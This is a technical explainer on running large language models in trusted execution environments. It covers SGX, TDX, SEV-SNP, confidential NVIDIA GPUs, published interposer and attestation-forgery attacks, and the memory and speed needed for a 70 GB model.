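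The owner could also tamper with the GPU's answer. To detect this, Slalom uses a test by the mathematician Freivalds. The enclave picks a secret vector s, here (7, 5), and calculates Ws = (19, 43) in advance. If the result y is correct, multiplying y by s gives the same number as multiplying x by Ws:

- y · s = 26 × 7 + 18 × 5 = 272
- x · Ws = 3 × 19 + 5 × 43 = 272

If the GPU had returned 73 instead of 72, y would be (26, 19) and the first line would give 277. A wrong result passes only if its errors cancel out when multiplied by s, which the owner doesn't know. Slalom runs the test twice per layer. For a network of 50 layers, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is less than 1 in 22 billion. The enclave can reuse s because it never sends s to the GPU.

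The test takes one multiplication for each number in the input and the output. In this tiny example, that is as many as the calculation it checks, but with a large matrix it is far fewer. For a matrix of 28,672 × 8,192 weights, the test takes about 37,000 multiplications, compared with 235 million for the full calculation.

A network also applies nonlinear functions between its matrix multiplications, and the GPU can't compute these on masked data because subtracting the mask afterward wouldn't reliably give the right result. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero. If the input is −2 and the mask is 5, the GPU would receive 3 and return 3. Subtracting the mask would give −2, but the right answer is 0. So after each multiplication, the enclave has to remove the mask, apply the function and mask the new values for the next layer. In VGG16, these functions account for only about 1.5%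 of the computation, but computing them in the enclave requires moving more than 50 MB of data between the enclave and GPU for each image.

With masking and checking, VGG16 processed 10.7 times as many images per second as in an enclave alone, and a variant of MobileNet, a much smaller classifier, processed 4.1 times as many. Rounding the weights and inputs to whole numbers lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point. These speeds exclude the time spent preparing masks, and calculating rW takes as much arithmetic as running the layer on real data. Tramèr and Boneh intended the method for servers whose requests arrive irregularly, leaving idle time for this preparation. A server that is always busy would have to do it while users wait.

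Slalom also leaves the weights visible to the GPU's owner. That may be acceptable to a company that runs its own model and wants to assure users that it cannot read their data, but Slalom cannot keep a model secret when it runs on somebody else's machine.

### Masks for every layer and every token

A language model needs new masks and corrections for each token. Each layer of the example model has seven weight matrices, and the enclave needs a correction for every number they produce. At 4 bytes each, these add up quickly:

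- 8,192 + 1,024 + 1,024 + 8,192 + 28,672 + 28,672 + 8,192 = 83,968 numbers per layer
- 83,968 numbers × 80 layers × 4 bytes ≈ 27 MB per token
- 27 MB × 8,192 tokens ≈ 220 GB for one conversation

The corrections for a single conversation would therefore be three times as large as the model, and the enclave could use them only once. Several of the matrices share an input, so each layer needs four round trips to the GPU rather than seven, but that still adds up to 320 round trips per token.

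The enclave could instead calculate corrections as it goes. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) tried this in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, using Llama 3 8B in a system that masks the input to only one matrix per layer. With a prompt of 128 tokens, the first token of the answer took 187 seconds. For that one matrix, the enclave's arithmetic took more than 70 milliseconds per layer and token. In the 70-billion-weight model, the same matrix is four times as large and there are 80 layers, so the arithmetic would take about 22 seconds per token. Their program used a single thread, so a faster implementation is possible.

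Some systems save time by mixing new masks from a small set prepared in advance. In the same test, this cut the wait from 187 seconds to 3.6 seconds. But the mixtures are predictable enough that Saini and colleagues could recover the secrets protecting the model.

Attention, the step in which a model compares the current token with earlier ones, causes a further difficulty. It multiplies two sets of numbers, queries q and keys k, that both depend on the user's text. With masks r and t, the GPU would return

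(q + r)(k + t) = qk + qt + rk + rt

and the enclave could prepare only the last term in advance. *TEESlice* (2024) gets around this by retraining the model with a simpler, linear form of attention, but replacing all the attention this way makes the model much less accurate. The enclave could also handle attention itself, but paging in the 2.7 GB cache of an 8,192-token conversation would take about eight seconds per token.

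Researchers still divide work this way, now with larger TEEs. In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) split two models of 3 to 4 billion weights between a confidential virtual machine and an ordinary GPU. They first showed that the data sent to the GPU must be masked, because an attacker could otherwise use it to reconstruct prompts with almost 80% accuracy. Their masks are random noise added to ordinary decimal numbers, which avoids Slalom's rounding. The split system was nearly twice as fast as the processor alone, and at most 43% faster than Slalom's method adapted to the same models. However, the formal privacy guarantee covers only a single operation, because covering all layers and tokens would require an overwhelming amount of noise.

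*SecureInfer* (2025), another recent design, splits a language model between an enclave and a GPU, and takes about twice as long as running the model on the GPU alone. Chrapek and colleagues ran a whole language model on a confidential GPU with about 4 to 8% overhead. Where such a GPU is available, splitting the model offers little speed advantage.

Newer processors also made most of these methods unnecessary. In 2020, Kim and colleagues expected the EPC to stay limited to perhaps a few gigabytes, so saving memory would remain worthwhile. Three years later, Lutsch and colleagues ran VGG19 on a server with second-generation SGX. The whole network fitted into the EPC, and the overhead was negligible.

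## How processor memory protection grew to hundreds of gigabytes

That server could hold the whole network because Intel had stopped using the integrity tree. Since the third generation of its Xeon Scalable processors, launched in 2021, Intel has encrypted enclave memory with AES-XTS, which needs no version numbers or counters. Intel gives the new maximum EPC as 512 GB per processor, up from 256 MB, or 1 TB on a server with two processors.

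The 70 GB model fits into 512 GB with plenty of room for its users' caches. But Intel sells fifth-generation processors with 512, 128 or 64 GB of protected memory, and on a 64 GB version the model would depend on secure paging again.

To make the EPC larger, Intel gave up protection against some attacks by people with physical access to the server's memory modules. Processors also read their memory much more slowly than GPUs do, so a model that fits in the EPC may still respond too slowly.

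### Why Intel gave up the tree

Intel engineers Johnson, Makaram and colleagues explained the decision in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2021). They write that customers had begun to put whole applications into enclaves, which challenged the assumption that an enclave would need little memory. Caching could have recovered some of the speed lost to a larger tree, but the engineers concluded that removing the tree would gain much more.

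With AES-XTS, the processor encrypts each 16-byte block using a secret key and the block's address, so a block moved to another address decrypts to nonsense. The encrypted data takes up the same amount of space as the original, and the processor needs nothing else from memory to decrypt it. The only remaining overhead is a small delay on each access.

Without tags to fetch, a language model can use nearly all the memory bandwidth for its weights, instead of half at best.

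The tree had also stopped a software-only attack. A server's memory system can be configured so that two addresses lead to the same memory cell. SGX keeps ordinary programs out of the EPC by checking addresses, so a program using the second address would bypass the check. The old engine would have detected any change made this way.

Intel replaced that protection with a single bit per line. Servers use error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits with each line to repair faults, and Intel used one of these bits to record whether an enclave wrote the line. If ordinary software reads an enclave's line, the processor returns a fixed value instead of the encrypted data. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software wrote, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX. The bit doesn't protect against two addresses inside the EPC that refer to the same line, so Intel's firmware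 checks for such duplicates when the machine starts.

Johnson and colleagues therefore rate the new design as equal to the old one against software attacks, but their comparison lists it as having no integrity or replay protection against hardware attacks. The Linux kernel documentation's *Software Guard eXtensions (SGX)* describes the same loss.

Intel could have kept replay protection by accepting slower programs and less usable memory. In *SecScale*, Sunny, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024) simulated Penglai, an earlier research design with a tree that covers 512 GB. The tree lowered performance on general computing benchmarks by 34%, and the counters for that much memory took up more than 8 GB. Their own design, SecScale, lets the processor use data before the checks have finished, because a failed check shuts the system down anyway. It was 10% faster than Penglai and still detected replay.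 The simulations did not test a language model, but they suggest that a large protected memory can keep replay protection.

### What a physical attacker gains

Suppose an enclave runs a model for paying customers and tracks how many answers each has left. One customer has an accomplice who can copy and overwrite the contents of the server's memory modules.

1. The customer buys 100 answers. The processor encrypts the line that contains the count and writes it to memory, and the accomplice copies the encrypted line.
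2. The customer uses all 100 answers, and the enclave writes a count of zero to the same address.
3. The accomplice puts the old line back.
4. The enclave reads the count. The key and the address are the same as before, so the line decrypts correctly, and the customer has 100 answers again.

Early SGX would have detected this in step 4 by comparing version numbers, but the newer design has none to compare. The accomplice never learned the key and needed to know only when to copy the line, not what it contained.

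The same trick could restore a permission that the enclave had withdrawn. Johnson and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can replay arbitrary data can inject code into an enclave. Replaying a model's weights achieves nothing because they do not change while the model is serving, but the KV cache and the serving program's records change constantly, so an attacker could replace them with older versions.

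Dropping the version numbers also weakened confidentiality. In early SGX, the same value was encrypted differently on every write. With AES-XTS, the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted block. If a block only ever contains "yes" or "no", somebody watching the memory sees two patterns and may work out which is which. In a technical paper on its memory protections, Intel (2026) advises programmers to mix random values into such data and change them with every write. Adding random values only once gives the attacker a longer list of patterns, but the list can still help identify the data.

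A block of the example model contains sixteen 8-bit weights, which would be far harder to guess than a yes-or-no value. The weights are still at risk if an attacker can obtain the keys that protect them.

### Protecting a whole virtual machine

SGX still requires software that can run inside an enclave, which often means adding a special layer between the program and the operating system. A confidential virtual machine runs an ordinary operating system and ordinary programs. It uses the server's general memory instead of an EPC, so its size is limited mainly by how much memory the server has. Chrapek and colleagues found Intel's version, TDX, considerably easier to work with than SGX, especially for complicated software. But the customer has to trust everything inside the virtual machine, including its operating system.

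AMD's SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine its own encryption key. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that a small separate processor on the chip generates the keys and that the hypervisor never has access to them. The memory controller selects the right key for each access, and the encryption also depends on the data's address, as in the newer SGX.

Encryption alone doesn't stop the hypervisor from swapping one page of memory for another, because it controls which physical page is used for each address in the guest (the software inside the virtual machine) and could swap pages without decrypting them. AMD's processors therefore use a table with one entry for every page, which records the page's owner, the guest address where it belongs, and whether the guest has accepted it.

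Suppose the guest has stored a document at address A, and the hypervisor wants it to read something else there.

1. The hypervisor assigns a different page to the guest at address A. The instruction for this always marks the new page as not yet accepted.
2. It changes its own records so that address A leads to the new page.
3. The guest reads from address A. The processor looks up the page in the table, sees that the guest has not accepted it, and raises an exception.
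4. The guest has already accepted a page at address A once, so it can conclude that the hypervisor has interfered, and it should stop. If it accepted the new page as well, the hypervisor could switch between the two pages at will.

The processor also checks the table when the hypervisor tries to write to a guest's page, which stops the hypervisor from writing old data back. The table uses 16 bytes for each 4 KB page, or about 320 MB for 80 GB of memory. The early SGX design would have needed more than 21 GB of records for the same amount of memory.

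The table is so small because it records who owns each page and nothing about its contents. According to Asad and colleagues, a guest that reads a private page is guaranteed to get either the value it last wrote or an exception. This holds if the attacker is the hypervisor, but someone who changes the contents of the memory modules directly never triggers the check. Asad and colleagues exclude invasive physical attacks from the threat model.

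Protection against software also depends on AMD's firmware being correct. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a missing check that could let an administrator compromise the integrity of guests on some processors in the recent Zen 5 generation. AMD is fixing the flaw through firmware updates.

Intel's TDX also gives each virtual machine its own key, but it takes management of private memory away from the hypervisor. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes the TDX Module, Intel-signed software that runs in a reserved part of memory and in a special processor mode. The module keeps the tables that translate a guest's private addresses and ensures that no page belongs to two guests. The hypervisor can change these tables only through the module.

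Both designs let the guest mark some pages as shared. The guest's private key does not protect these pages, and the hypervisor and devices can read them. Guests need shared pages for network traffic, for example, because an ordinary device cannot read their private memory.

### Logical and cryptographic integrity

TDX can detect memory tampering in two ways, depending on the processor and how the operator has configured it. In logical integrity mode, it uses an ownership bit for each line, much like the one in the newer SGX, to track whether the last write came from protected software. If the hypervisor overwrites a guest's line, the guest's next read fails instead of returning the altered data. If the hypervisor tries to read the line, it gets a fixed pattern.

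Cryptographic integrity mode adds a 28-bit tag to each line. The tag works much like those in early SGX but also covers the ownership bit. A random change has about a 1 in 268 million chance of passing the check.

The early SGX engine had to fetch its tags separately. Intel now stores them in the error-correcting memory, so they arrive with the data and use no extra bandwidth. This leaves less space for correcting memory faults, which makes the server somewhat less reliable. Intel says the tags also protect better against Rowhammer, an attack in which software flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells.

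The tags do not stop replay, because an old line still matches its old tag. *SecDDR* (2022), a proposal for securing the connection to memory, makes the same point about tags in general.

The table compares how well each design protects against someone with physical access to the memory, based on Johnson and colleagues' ratings for early SGX and Intel's ratings for the two modes.

| Physical attack | Early SGX | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
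| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading data | Protected | Partly protected | Partly protected |
| Altering data | Protected | Not protected | Partly protected |
| Putting back old data | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

Intel now describes the confidentiality SGX provides more cautiously. In 2021, Johnson and colleagues rated the newer SGX as protected against hardware attackers who read memory, with a footnote limiting this to attackers who see the encrypted data only once and not while it is changing. The 2026 paper gives the same condition but describes the protection as partial.

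### The interposer attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, three research projects showed that these limits matter in practice. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory.

In the Battering RAM attack, researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham used a board that cost less than 50 euros to access protected memory on both Intel and AMD servers. KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace and needs only limited physical access to the motherboard, which maintenance staff might have.

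WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recovered secrets from SGX on third-generation Xeon servers using an interposer that only read the memory traffic. According to Intel (2025), attackers could use either method to obtain the keys that sign SGX attestation reports.

Researchers at the same two universities then extended the work to servers with newer DDR5 memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their equipment for less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had every security update and full trusted status. With such a key, an attacker can sign a report for any software on any computer, including one with no protection. They also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on a recent AMD processor, even though AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory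 from the hypervisor.

The consequences extend to GPUs. A confidential GPU signs a report about itself, but a remote party also needs the confidential virtual machine's report to know that the GPU is attached to a protected system. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They could then pass NVIDIA's checks while running unprotected GPU workloads, without having to break into a GPU.

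This defeats attestation for the owner of the 70 GB model. The forged reports pass every check, so the owner sends the decryption key to an unprotected machine, where the attacker can copy all the weights. The attacker does not need to guess the weights from encrypted memory, which would have been hard.

Intel replied that such attacks fall outside the protection it had promised. It pointed to the 2021 paper by Johnson and colleagues and said it did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel kept this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its announcement about the DDR5 attack. AMD also treats physical attacks as out of scope and plans no mitigation, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

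As Intel says, it had published these limits four years earlier, but some customers had relied on the technology for the very protection it lacked. Chuang and colleagues describe blockchain networks that let anyone join with their own server if it presents a valid attestation report. The operators of these servers have unrestricted physical access to them.

Intel recommends cryptographic integrity as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It is available on fifth-generation Xeons and on the Xeon 6 models with P-cores, Intel's faster type of core. It offers little protection against an attacker who only observes memory traffic, since data is encrypted the same way with or without it. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that no update can change the encryption on existing processors.

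The remaining option is to control who can reach the machine. Intel says that a platform's owner can use its certificates to show which machines it controls, so a customer could refuse reports from any others. Chuang and colleagues see deployments moving towards checks of this kind. A customer who does this trusts the cloud company to guard its buildings and supervise its technicians, but doesn't have to trust it to keep its administrators out of the software. This may be acceptable to a company that already rents from a large provider, but it is a poor basis for sending a valuable model to an unknown operator.

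### Running a language model in a processor's protected memory

Chrapek and colleagues published the most detailed test of language models on protected processors in September 2025. They used two servers, each with two fifth-generation Xeons and 512 GB of DDR5 memory. One had 32 cores per processor and the other had 60. These processors include AMX, a unit for matrix arithmetic. Intel supplied hardware and support for the study.

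The researchers tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, at 16 and 8 bits per weight. They compared SGX and TDX with the same machine running without protection. They also compared them with an ordinary virtual machine, to separate the performance overhead of security from that of virtualisation. They used Intel's inference software because it was much faster on these processors than the alternatives, such as vLLM, which was 50% slower in their test.

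The main single-processor results come from the 7-billion-weight model, with 1,024-token prompts and 128-token answers. The throughput test ran six requests at once and kept four candidate answers for each. The latency test ran a single request.

| Configuration | Overhead |
| --- | --- |
| SGX, compared with no protection | 4.8 to 6.2% |
| Ordinary virtual machine, compared with no virtualisation | 1.8 to 5.4% |
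| TDX, compared with no protection or virtualisation | 5.5 to 10.7% |
| TDX, compared with an ordinary virtual machine | 3.0 to 7.0% |

The last row is the relevant comparison for a customer who would rent a virtual machine anyway. Every configuration was faster than 200 milliseconds per token, which the researchers took as average reading speed. The plotted latencies exclude about 0.6% of samples as outliers, so occasional tokens took longer than shown. Five other models of similar size had overheads of 3.1 to 13.1%.

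Larger batches reduced the overhead because the processor does more arithmetic for each byte it reads. With 8-bit weights and short prompts, TDX reduced throughput by 9 to 11% in small batches and by 6% or less at a batch size of 64. With 16-bit weights, the reduction was about 2% at the same batch size. Longer prompts also lowered the overhead, up to about 2,048 tokens. Beyond that, the growing KV cache caused more memory reads and the overhead rose again.

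Some configurations were much worse:

- Using both processors raised the TDX overhead to between 12 and 24%, and SGX reached 230%. The hardware encrypts traffic between the processors. The software for TDX and SGX also failed to keep data in the memory nearest to the processor that needed it.
- Dividing a single processor's memory into several zones, a setting that normally speeds up such work, increased the overhead from about 5% to 42%.
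- Running 8-bit models without AMX cut throughput by up to 96%, because Intel's software had no efficient alternative for them.

The 70-billion-weight model ran across both processors and therefore suffered from the first problem. It missed the target of 200 milliseconds per token.

In the same study, systems that search a collection of documents to help answer a question ran 6 to 7% slower than without protection when the database was also inside TDX.

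For comparison, they rented an NVIDIA H100 GPU with 94 GB of memory and ran the 7-billion-weight model on it. The GPU was far faster, and its confidential mode cost 4.4 to 7.5% of throughput, with the smallest losses at large batches and long prompts. (Other groups have since measured many more GPU configurations.)

The cost comparison used Google Cloud's spot prices, the discounted rates for spare capacity. When serving one request at a time, the confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the TDX processors. The gap narrowed as the batch grew, and at 128 requests the two cost about the same. Longer prompts eroded the processors' advantage even faster. At a batch size of four, doubling the prompt length turned their 86% advantage into a 10% disadvantage.

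These prices apply to a small model that leaves most of an expensive GPU idle. A 70-billion-weight model keeps the GPU much busier, so we can't assume the result applies to it. Spot prices also change, so a deployer would have to redo the calculation with current ones. The study does show that protected processors can run small models at an acceptable speed, and cheaply if there are few users.

### The bandwidth bound for 70 GB

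Each processor in these servers has eight memory modules rated at 4,800 million transfers per second, with 8 bytes per transfer. Together they can deliver about 307 GB/s. Reading the example model's 70 GB once therefore takes at least

70 GB / 307 GB/s ≈ 228 ms.

An early SGX enclave would have needed about 214 seconds for paging alone, so the newer hardware is roughly 900 times as fast, but still slow for a conversation. The table uses the same 8,192-token conversations as before, and the column for two processors assumes that each processor reads half of the data from its own memory.

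| Conversations | Minimum step time, one processor | Most tokens per second in total, one processor | Minimum step time, two processors | Minimum step time, H200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 237 ms | 4.2 | 118 ms | 15.1 ms |
| 8 | 298 ms | 27 | 149 ms | 19.1 ms |
| 16 | 368 ms | 44 | 184 ms | 23.5 ms |

A single processor misses the 200-millisecond target even with one user and no protection overhead. Two processors could meet it in theory, but only with careful data placement, which TDX did not achieve in the tests. At 16 bits per weight, two processors would need at least 228 ms for the weights alone, which would be enough to explain why the largest model was too slow.

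More memory doesn't speed up token generation. A server with a full 512 GB EPC could hold the model and the caches for about 160 conversations, but reading all that memory would take around 1.7 seconds, and every user would wait that long for each token. Doubling the memory bandwidth would halve the times in the table, but the processor would still be about eight times slower than the H200.

Models that read less data per token are better suited to processors. A model with 7 billion 8-bit weights needs at least about 23 ms per token on one processor. A 70 GB mixture-of-experts model that used only a tenth of its weights for each token would have the same minimum for a single user and would benefit from the large protected memory.

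The 70 GB model could also run on a processor when nobody is waiting for the answers. It could produce at most about 3.8 million tokens a day if it processed sixteen documents at a time. That may be enough for a firm that summarises its records overnight. A live service with many users needs the weights in a GPU's high-bandwidth memory.

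## How a confidential GPU protects its memory, and which models fit

NVIDIA's H100 was the first commercial GPU with a confidential mode. It has 80 GB of memory, roughly 800 times as much as an early enclave could use. The weights are stored there unencrypted, so the GPU can read them at full speed. They stay secret because the GPU blocks the host from accessing its memory before loading them, and weights and user data then enter or leave only in encrypted form.

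The 70 GB model barely fits on an 80 GB H100, leaving too little memory to serve users. It fits comfortably on an H200 or a B200.

### From reset to loaded weights

In the simplest arrangement, the host assigns one whole GPU to one confidential virtual machine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) outlines the start-up sequence. Gu and colleagues reconstructed many of the sequence's details by intercepting the driver's communication with an H100.

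1. The operator turns on confidential mode and resets the GPU. The card stores the setting, so it survives later restarts.
2. The GPU closes its protected memory and most of its control registers to the host.
3. The confidential virtual machine starts, and its NVIDIA driver agrees on secret keys with the GPU.
4. A verifier checks signed reports from the processor and the GPU.
5. The virtual machine marks the GPU as ready for work, and the model's owner sends the key that decrypts the weights.
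6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU, encrypted with the keys from step 3. They then stay in HBM.

Much of the GPU's firmware comes with the driver, which places it in unprotected memory, where the host could alter it. A small security processor on the GPU therefore copies in the first piece and checks its NVIDIA signature before running it. That piece then checks the next.

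To find out how much the GPU hides from the host, Gu and colleagues read its entire 16 MB register space, four bytes at a time, with confidential mode off and then on. About 4.2 million reads returned a nonzero value 7.94% of the time with the mode off, but only 0.02% of the time (1,042 reads) with it on. NVIDIA does not publish what those remaining registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are all harmless.

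Once a unit that runs programs has used protected memory, the GPU blocks it from all other memory, so a faulty program cannot write unencrypted weights where the host could read them. Data leaves mainly through copy engines, which have their own encryption hardware.

### Keys for the link

The driver and the GPU establish a shared secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each side sends the other a public value, then combines the value it receives with its own private number. Both calculations produce the same secret, which someone who sees only the public values could not feasibly calculate.

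The driver and an H100 derive 44 keys from this secret for different kinds of traffic. The GPU's eight copy engines use 32 of them. Each engine has four keys, two for the driver's own traffic and two for that of ordinary programs, with one key for each direction.

Every encrypted message carries a tag that reveals any changes to it, and its encryption depends on a number that increases with each message. The sender and receiver each keep their own count. If the host records message 1,000 and resends it when the GPU should receive message 1,501, the GPU decrypts it with the number 1,501, the tag does not match, and the transfer fails.

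This protects the link against replay attacks, which newer SGX no longer does for its memory. It adds little overhead because messages arrive in order, so one counter at each end is enough for a whole stream. Protecting memory the same way would take a version number for every line, because a processor can read memory in any order.

The supply of numbers is finite, so the software has to replace a key before they run out. NVIDIA's software can do this automatically, but not in every mode. Its August 2025 release notes list key replacement as unsupported on the B200 (NVIDIA, 2025). Where keys are not replaced often enough, NVIDIA advises restarting the virtual machine, which creates new keys. A deployer who plans to keep a server running for months should check whether the current release has removed this limit.

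### Proving which GPU is at the other end

A shared secret alone does not prove that the other party is an NVIDIA GPU, so the proof starts with a key that NVIDIA burns into each chip during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines this key with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key. It signs its reports with the second key and uses the built-in key to sign a certificate for the second one.

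The verifier starts by sending the GPU a random number, as Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe. The GPU includes that number in its report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The verifier then does the following:

- It checks a chain of five certificates from the GPU's signing key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
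- It asks an NVIDIA server whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
- It checks the signature on the report, which holds 64 records with hashes of firmware and settings.
- It downloads the expected values for that driver and firmware version from NVIDIA and compares them with the report.

If any value differs, the GPU fails the check.

The model's owner also needs the processor's report on the virtual machine, and NVIDIA offers a remote service that checks both reports together. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, this check normally happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to later requests.

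The weights then reach the virtual machine encrypted with the owner's key, and the virtual machine decrypts them in its private memory. The GPU cannot read that memory, so the driver encrypts the weights again with a session key and puts them in a bounce buffer that both the GPU and the host can read. The GPU's copy engine fetches them, checks their authentication tags and decrypts them into HBM. When the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU deletes the keys and wipes its memory before the host can access it again.

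### Why the protected memory can be so large

Early SGX needed its integrity tree because the memory chips sat outside the processor's package. A GPU's HBM is in the same package as the GPU chip, and NVIDIA assumes in its threat model that no attacker can get inside that package.

The GPU therefore has to check only where a request comes from. It blocks any host request for protected memory, whichever of the 1.25 billion lines in an 80 GB memory the request is for. The check needs no record of what any line contains, so it works as well for 183 GB as for 80 GB.

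Confidential mode therefore takes up little memory. Asad and Grunseid found that it reserves 700 MB on a B200, however much work the GPU does. The driver uses this memory for items it has to move into protected memory, not for integrity data.

Memory bandwidth also stays the same. The GPU reads unencrypted weights from HBM to generate each token, just as it does with confidential mode off, so the minimum times calculated earlier for an H200 still hold.

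The drawback is that the package is the HBM's only defense against physical access. An attacker who got through it could read the weights, change them or restore old data, and the GPU has no integrity tree to detect the change.

### Is the HBM encrypted?

Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200, do not encrypt their memory. Gu and colleagues note that code and data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory while it works on them. NVIDIA relies instead on having the chip and memory in the same package, where common attack tools such as interposers cannot get between them.

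Accounts conflict on whether Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts its GPU memory. Chrapek and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the B100, a close relative of the B200, adds HBM encryption, but they had not tested it because no cloud offered it in confidential mode at the time. Asad and Grunseid also describe data as encrypted in GPU memory, but they measured only speed and assumed the hardware was secure.

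NVIDIA's documents from August 2025 do not support the claim that Blackwell encrypts its HBM. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe new encryption between Blackwell GPUs and a future way to encrypt the link to the processor without bounce buffers, but they do not mention HBM encryption. They refer to keys for "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but that passage also covers Hopper, whose HBM is unencrypted.

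In its release notes, NVIDIA states that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU with external memory chips, encrypts the traffic between the GPU and that memory. The entry for the B200, whose memory is inside the GPU package, is almost identical but omits this statement. The difference fits the design, because memory outside the package needs encryption, while memory inside it is supposed to be out of an attacker's reach.

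The B200's nearly unchanged computing speed doesn't show whether its HBM is encrypted, because fast encryption hardware might not cause a slowdown. A deployer should assume that the HBM is unencrypted unless NVIDIA confirms otherwise.

Gu and colleagues argue that dense wiring and protective layers make it hard to open a modern GPU's package and probe the memory inside, and that an attacker would probably destroy the chip. Nertney and Mandakolathur likewise exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". Such judgements about difficulty can become outdated, as the cheap interposers for DDR5 memory showed. For now, the processor's memory modules are the easier target for someone with access to the server, so a deployer concerned about physical attacks should worry about the modules first.

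### What the host can still see

The driver and the GPU exchange commands through shared memory. Gu and colleagues identified six routes by which data travels between the two, examined those routes on an H100 with two driver versions, and reported the weaknesses they found to NVIDIA.

The driver encrypts the content of each management command but leaves most of the surrounding bookkeeping readable, so the host can see when commands start and finish. The host can also change the pointers that mark the next command to read or write, which might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands.

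Another route carries small blocks of memory. The researchers recorded all 4,394 transfers on it during the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of up to 256 bytes took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took much longer, so the host might be able to infer a transfer's size from its duration. The researchers suggest making all such transfers take the same time or adding random delays. Other routes leave pointers and completion signals exposed.

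None of these findings reveals a prompt or a weight. However, Gu and colleagues could not assess the sixth route, because NVIDIA keeps that part of its software closed. Ordinary GPU programs use this route, and it carries a language model's weights and prompts.

Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 GiB from a B200 to its virtual machine and counted 17,505 calls to the decryption software, which handled 8.44 GiB in total. The data on this route therefore arrives encrypted, but the test does not show whether the surrounding bookkeeping leaks. Gu and colleagues conclude that the mode secures bulk data, "but not always the context around it".

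In confidential mode, an NVIDIA GPU also turns off its performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing, and its hardware debugging port. The server's remote management controller can read little beyond the card's general health.

### Which models fit on one GPU

The memory left for users' conversations follows from a subtraction:

tokens of cache = (usable memory − weights − reservation − working space) / bytes per token

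Each token takes 327,680 bytes in the example model's 16-bit cache. An 80 GB H100 has at most 10 GB left after the weights, enough for about 30,000 tokens. A B200 with 183 GB of usable memory has 113 GB left, enough for about 345,000. The B200's 700 MB reservation takes up space that could hold about 2,100 tokens, or a quarter of an 8,192-token conversation.

These are upper limits. The last column of the table uses more realistic figures: 73 GB for the weights (the size of the file that vLLM lists), 0.7 GB for the reservation, and an assumed 4 GB of working space. Asad and Grunseid measured the reservation only on the B200, so its size on the other GPUs is also an assumption.

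| GPU | Memory | Left after 70 GB of weights | Most tokens of cache | Most 8,192-token conversations | With realistic allowances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 80 GB | 10 GB | 30,500 | 3 | 0 |
| H100 NVL | 94 GB | 24 GB | 73,200 | 8 | 6 |
| H200 NVL | 141 GB | 71 GB | 216,700 | 26 | 23 |
| B200 | 183 GB | 113 GB | 344,800 | 42 | 39 |

The 80 GB H100 can load the model but would have room for only about 7,000 tokens of cache, less than one of these conversations needs. Storing the cache at 8 bits would double that, still too little for a service with several users. Even without the 0.7 GB that confidential mode reserves, there would be room for only one conversation.

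An owner of such a GPU could instead store the weights at 4 bits each, if the loss of accuracy is acceptable. The weights would then take up 35 GB and leave up to 45 GB, enough for sixteen conversations before allowing for other memory use.

A long conversation of 131,072 tokens needs 43 GB of cache. Neither H100 can hold that alongside the 8-bit weights, but an H200 can hold one such conversation and a B200 can hold two.

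At 16 bits per weight, the model needs 140 GB. That leaves 43 GB on a B200 but only 1 GB on an H200, which is too little to be useful in practice. Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 120 billion weights, stored at about 4 bits each, on a single B200. A model with 397 billion 8-bit weights would need at least three B200s.

A program that runs out of GPU memory normally stops with an error. A program that uses NVIDIA's unified memory may keep running, because the driver moves pages between the GPU and the virtual machine as needed. In confidential mode, the driver encrypts these pages and sends them through the bounce buffers. This resembles the secure paging of early SGX, and would similarly slow down a model that relied on it for every token. The deployer should therefore check that the weights and the cache are in HBM, even if the model produces answers.

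As of September 2025, according to Chrapek and colleagues, NVIDIA did not support confidential mode on GPUs divided into separate instances, so even a customer running a 7 GB model confidentially had to pay for a whole GPU.

### Where the mode is available

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Rubin as supported GPU generations, but support depends on the exact product. Among Blackwell GPUs, NVIDIA names the RTX PRO 6000 and the B200 and B300 server systems. The DGX Spark, a small computer with a Blackwell chip, does not support confidential computing, according to the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*.

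Chrapek and colleagues report that Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud offered the H100 in confidential mode in September 2025. Azure's version has 94 GB of memory, enough for the example model and about six conversations. In 2026, Google Cloud added a preview of confidential machines with the RTX PRO 6000, which NVIDIA called the first confidential Blackwell offering in the cloud.

That announcement did not include a confidential B200. Anyone who wants one may have to buy or lease a dedicated server, but it is worth first asking cloud providers what they currently offer.

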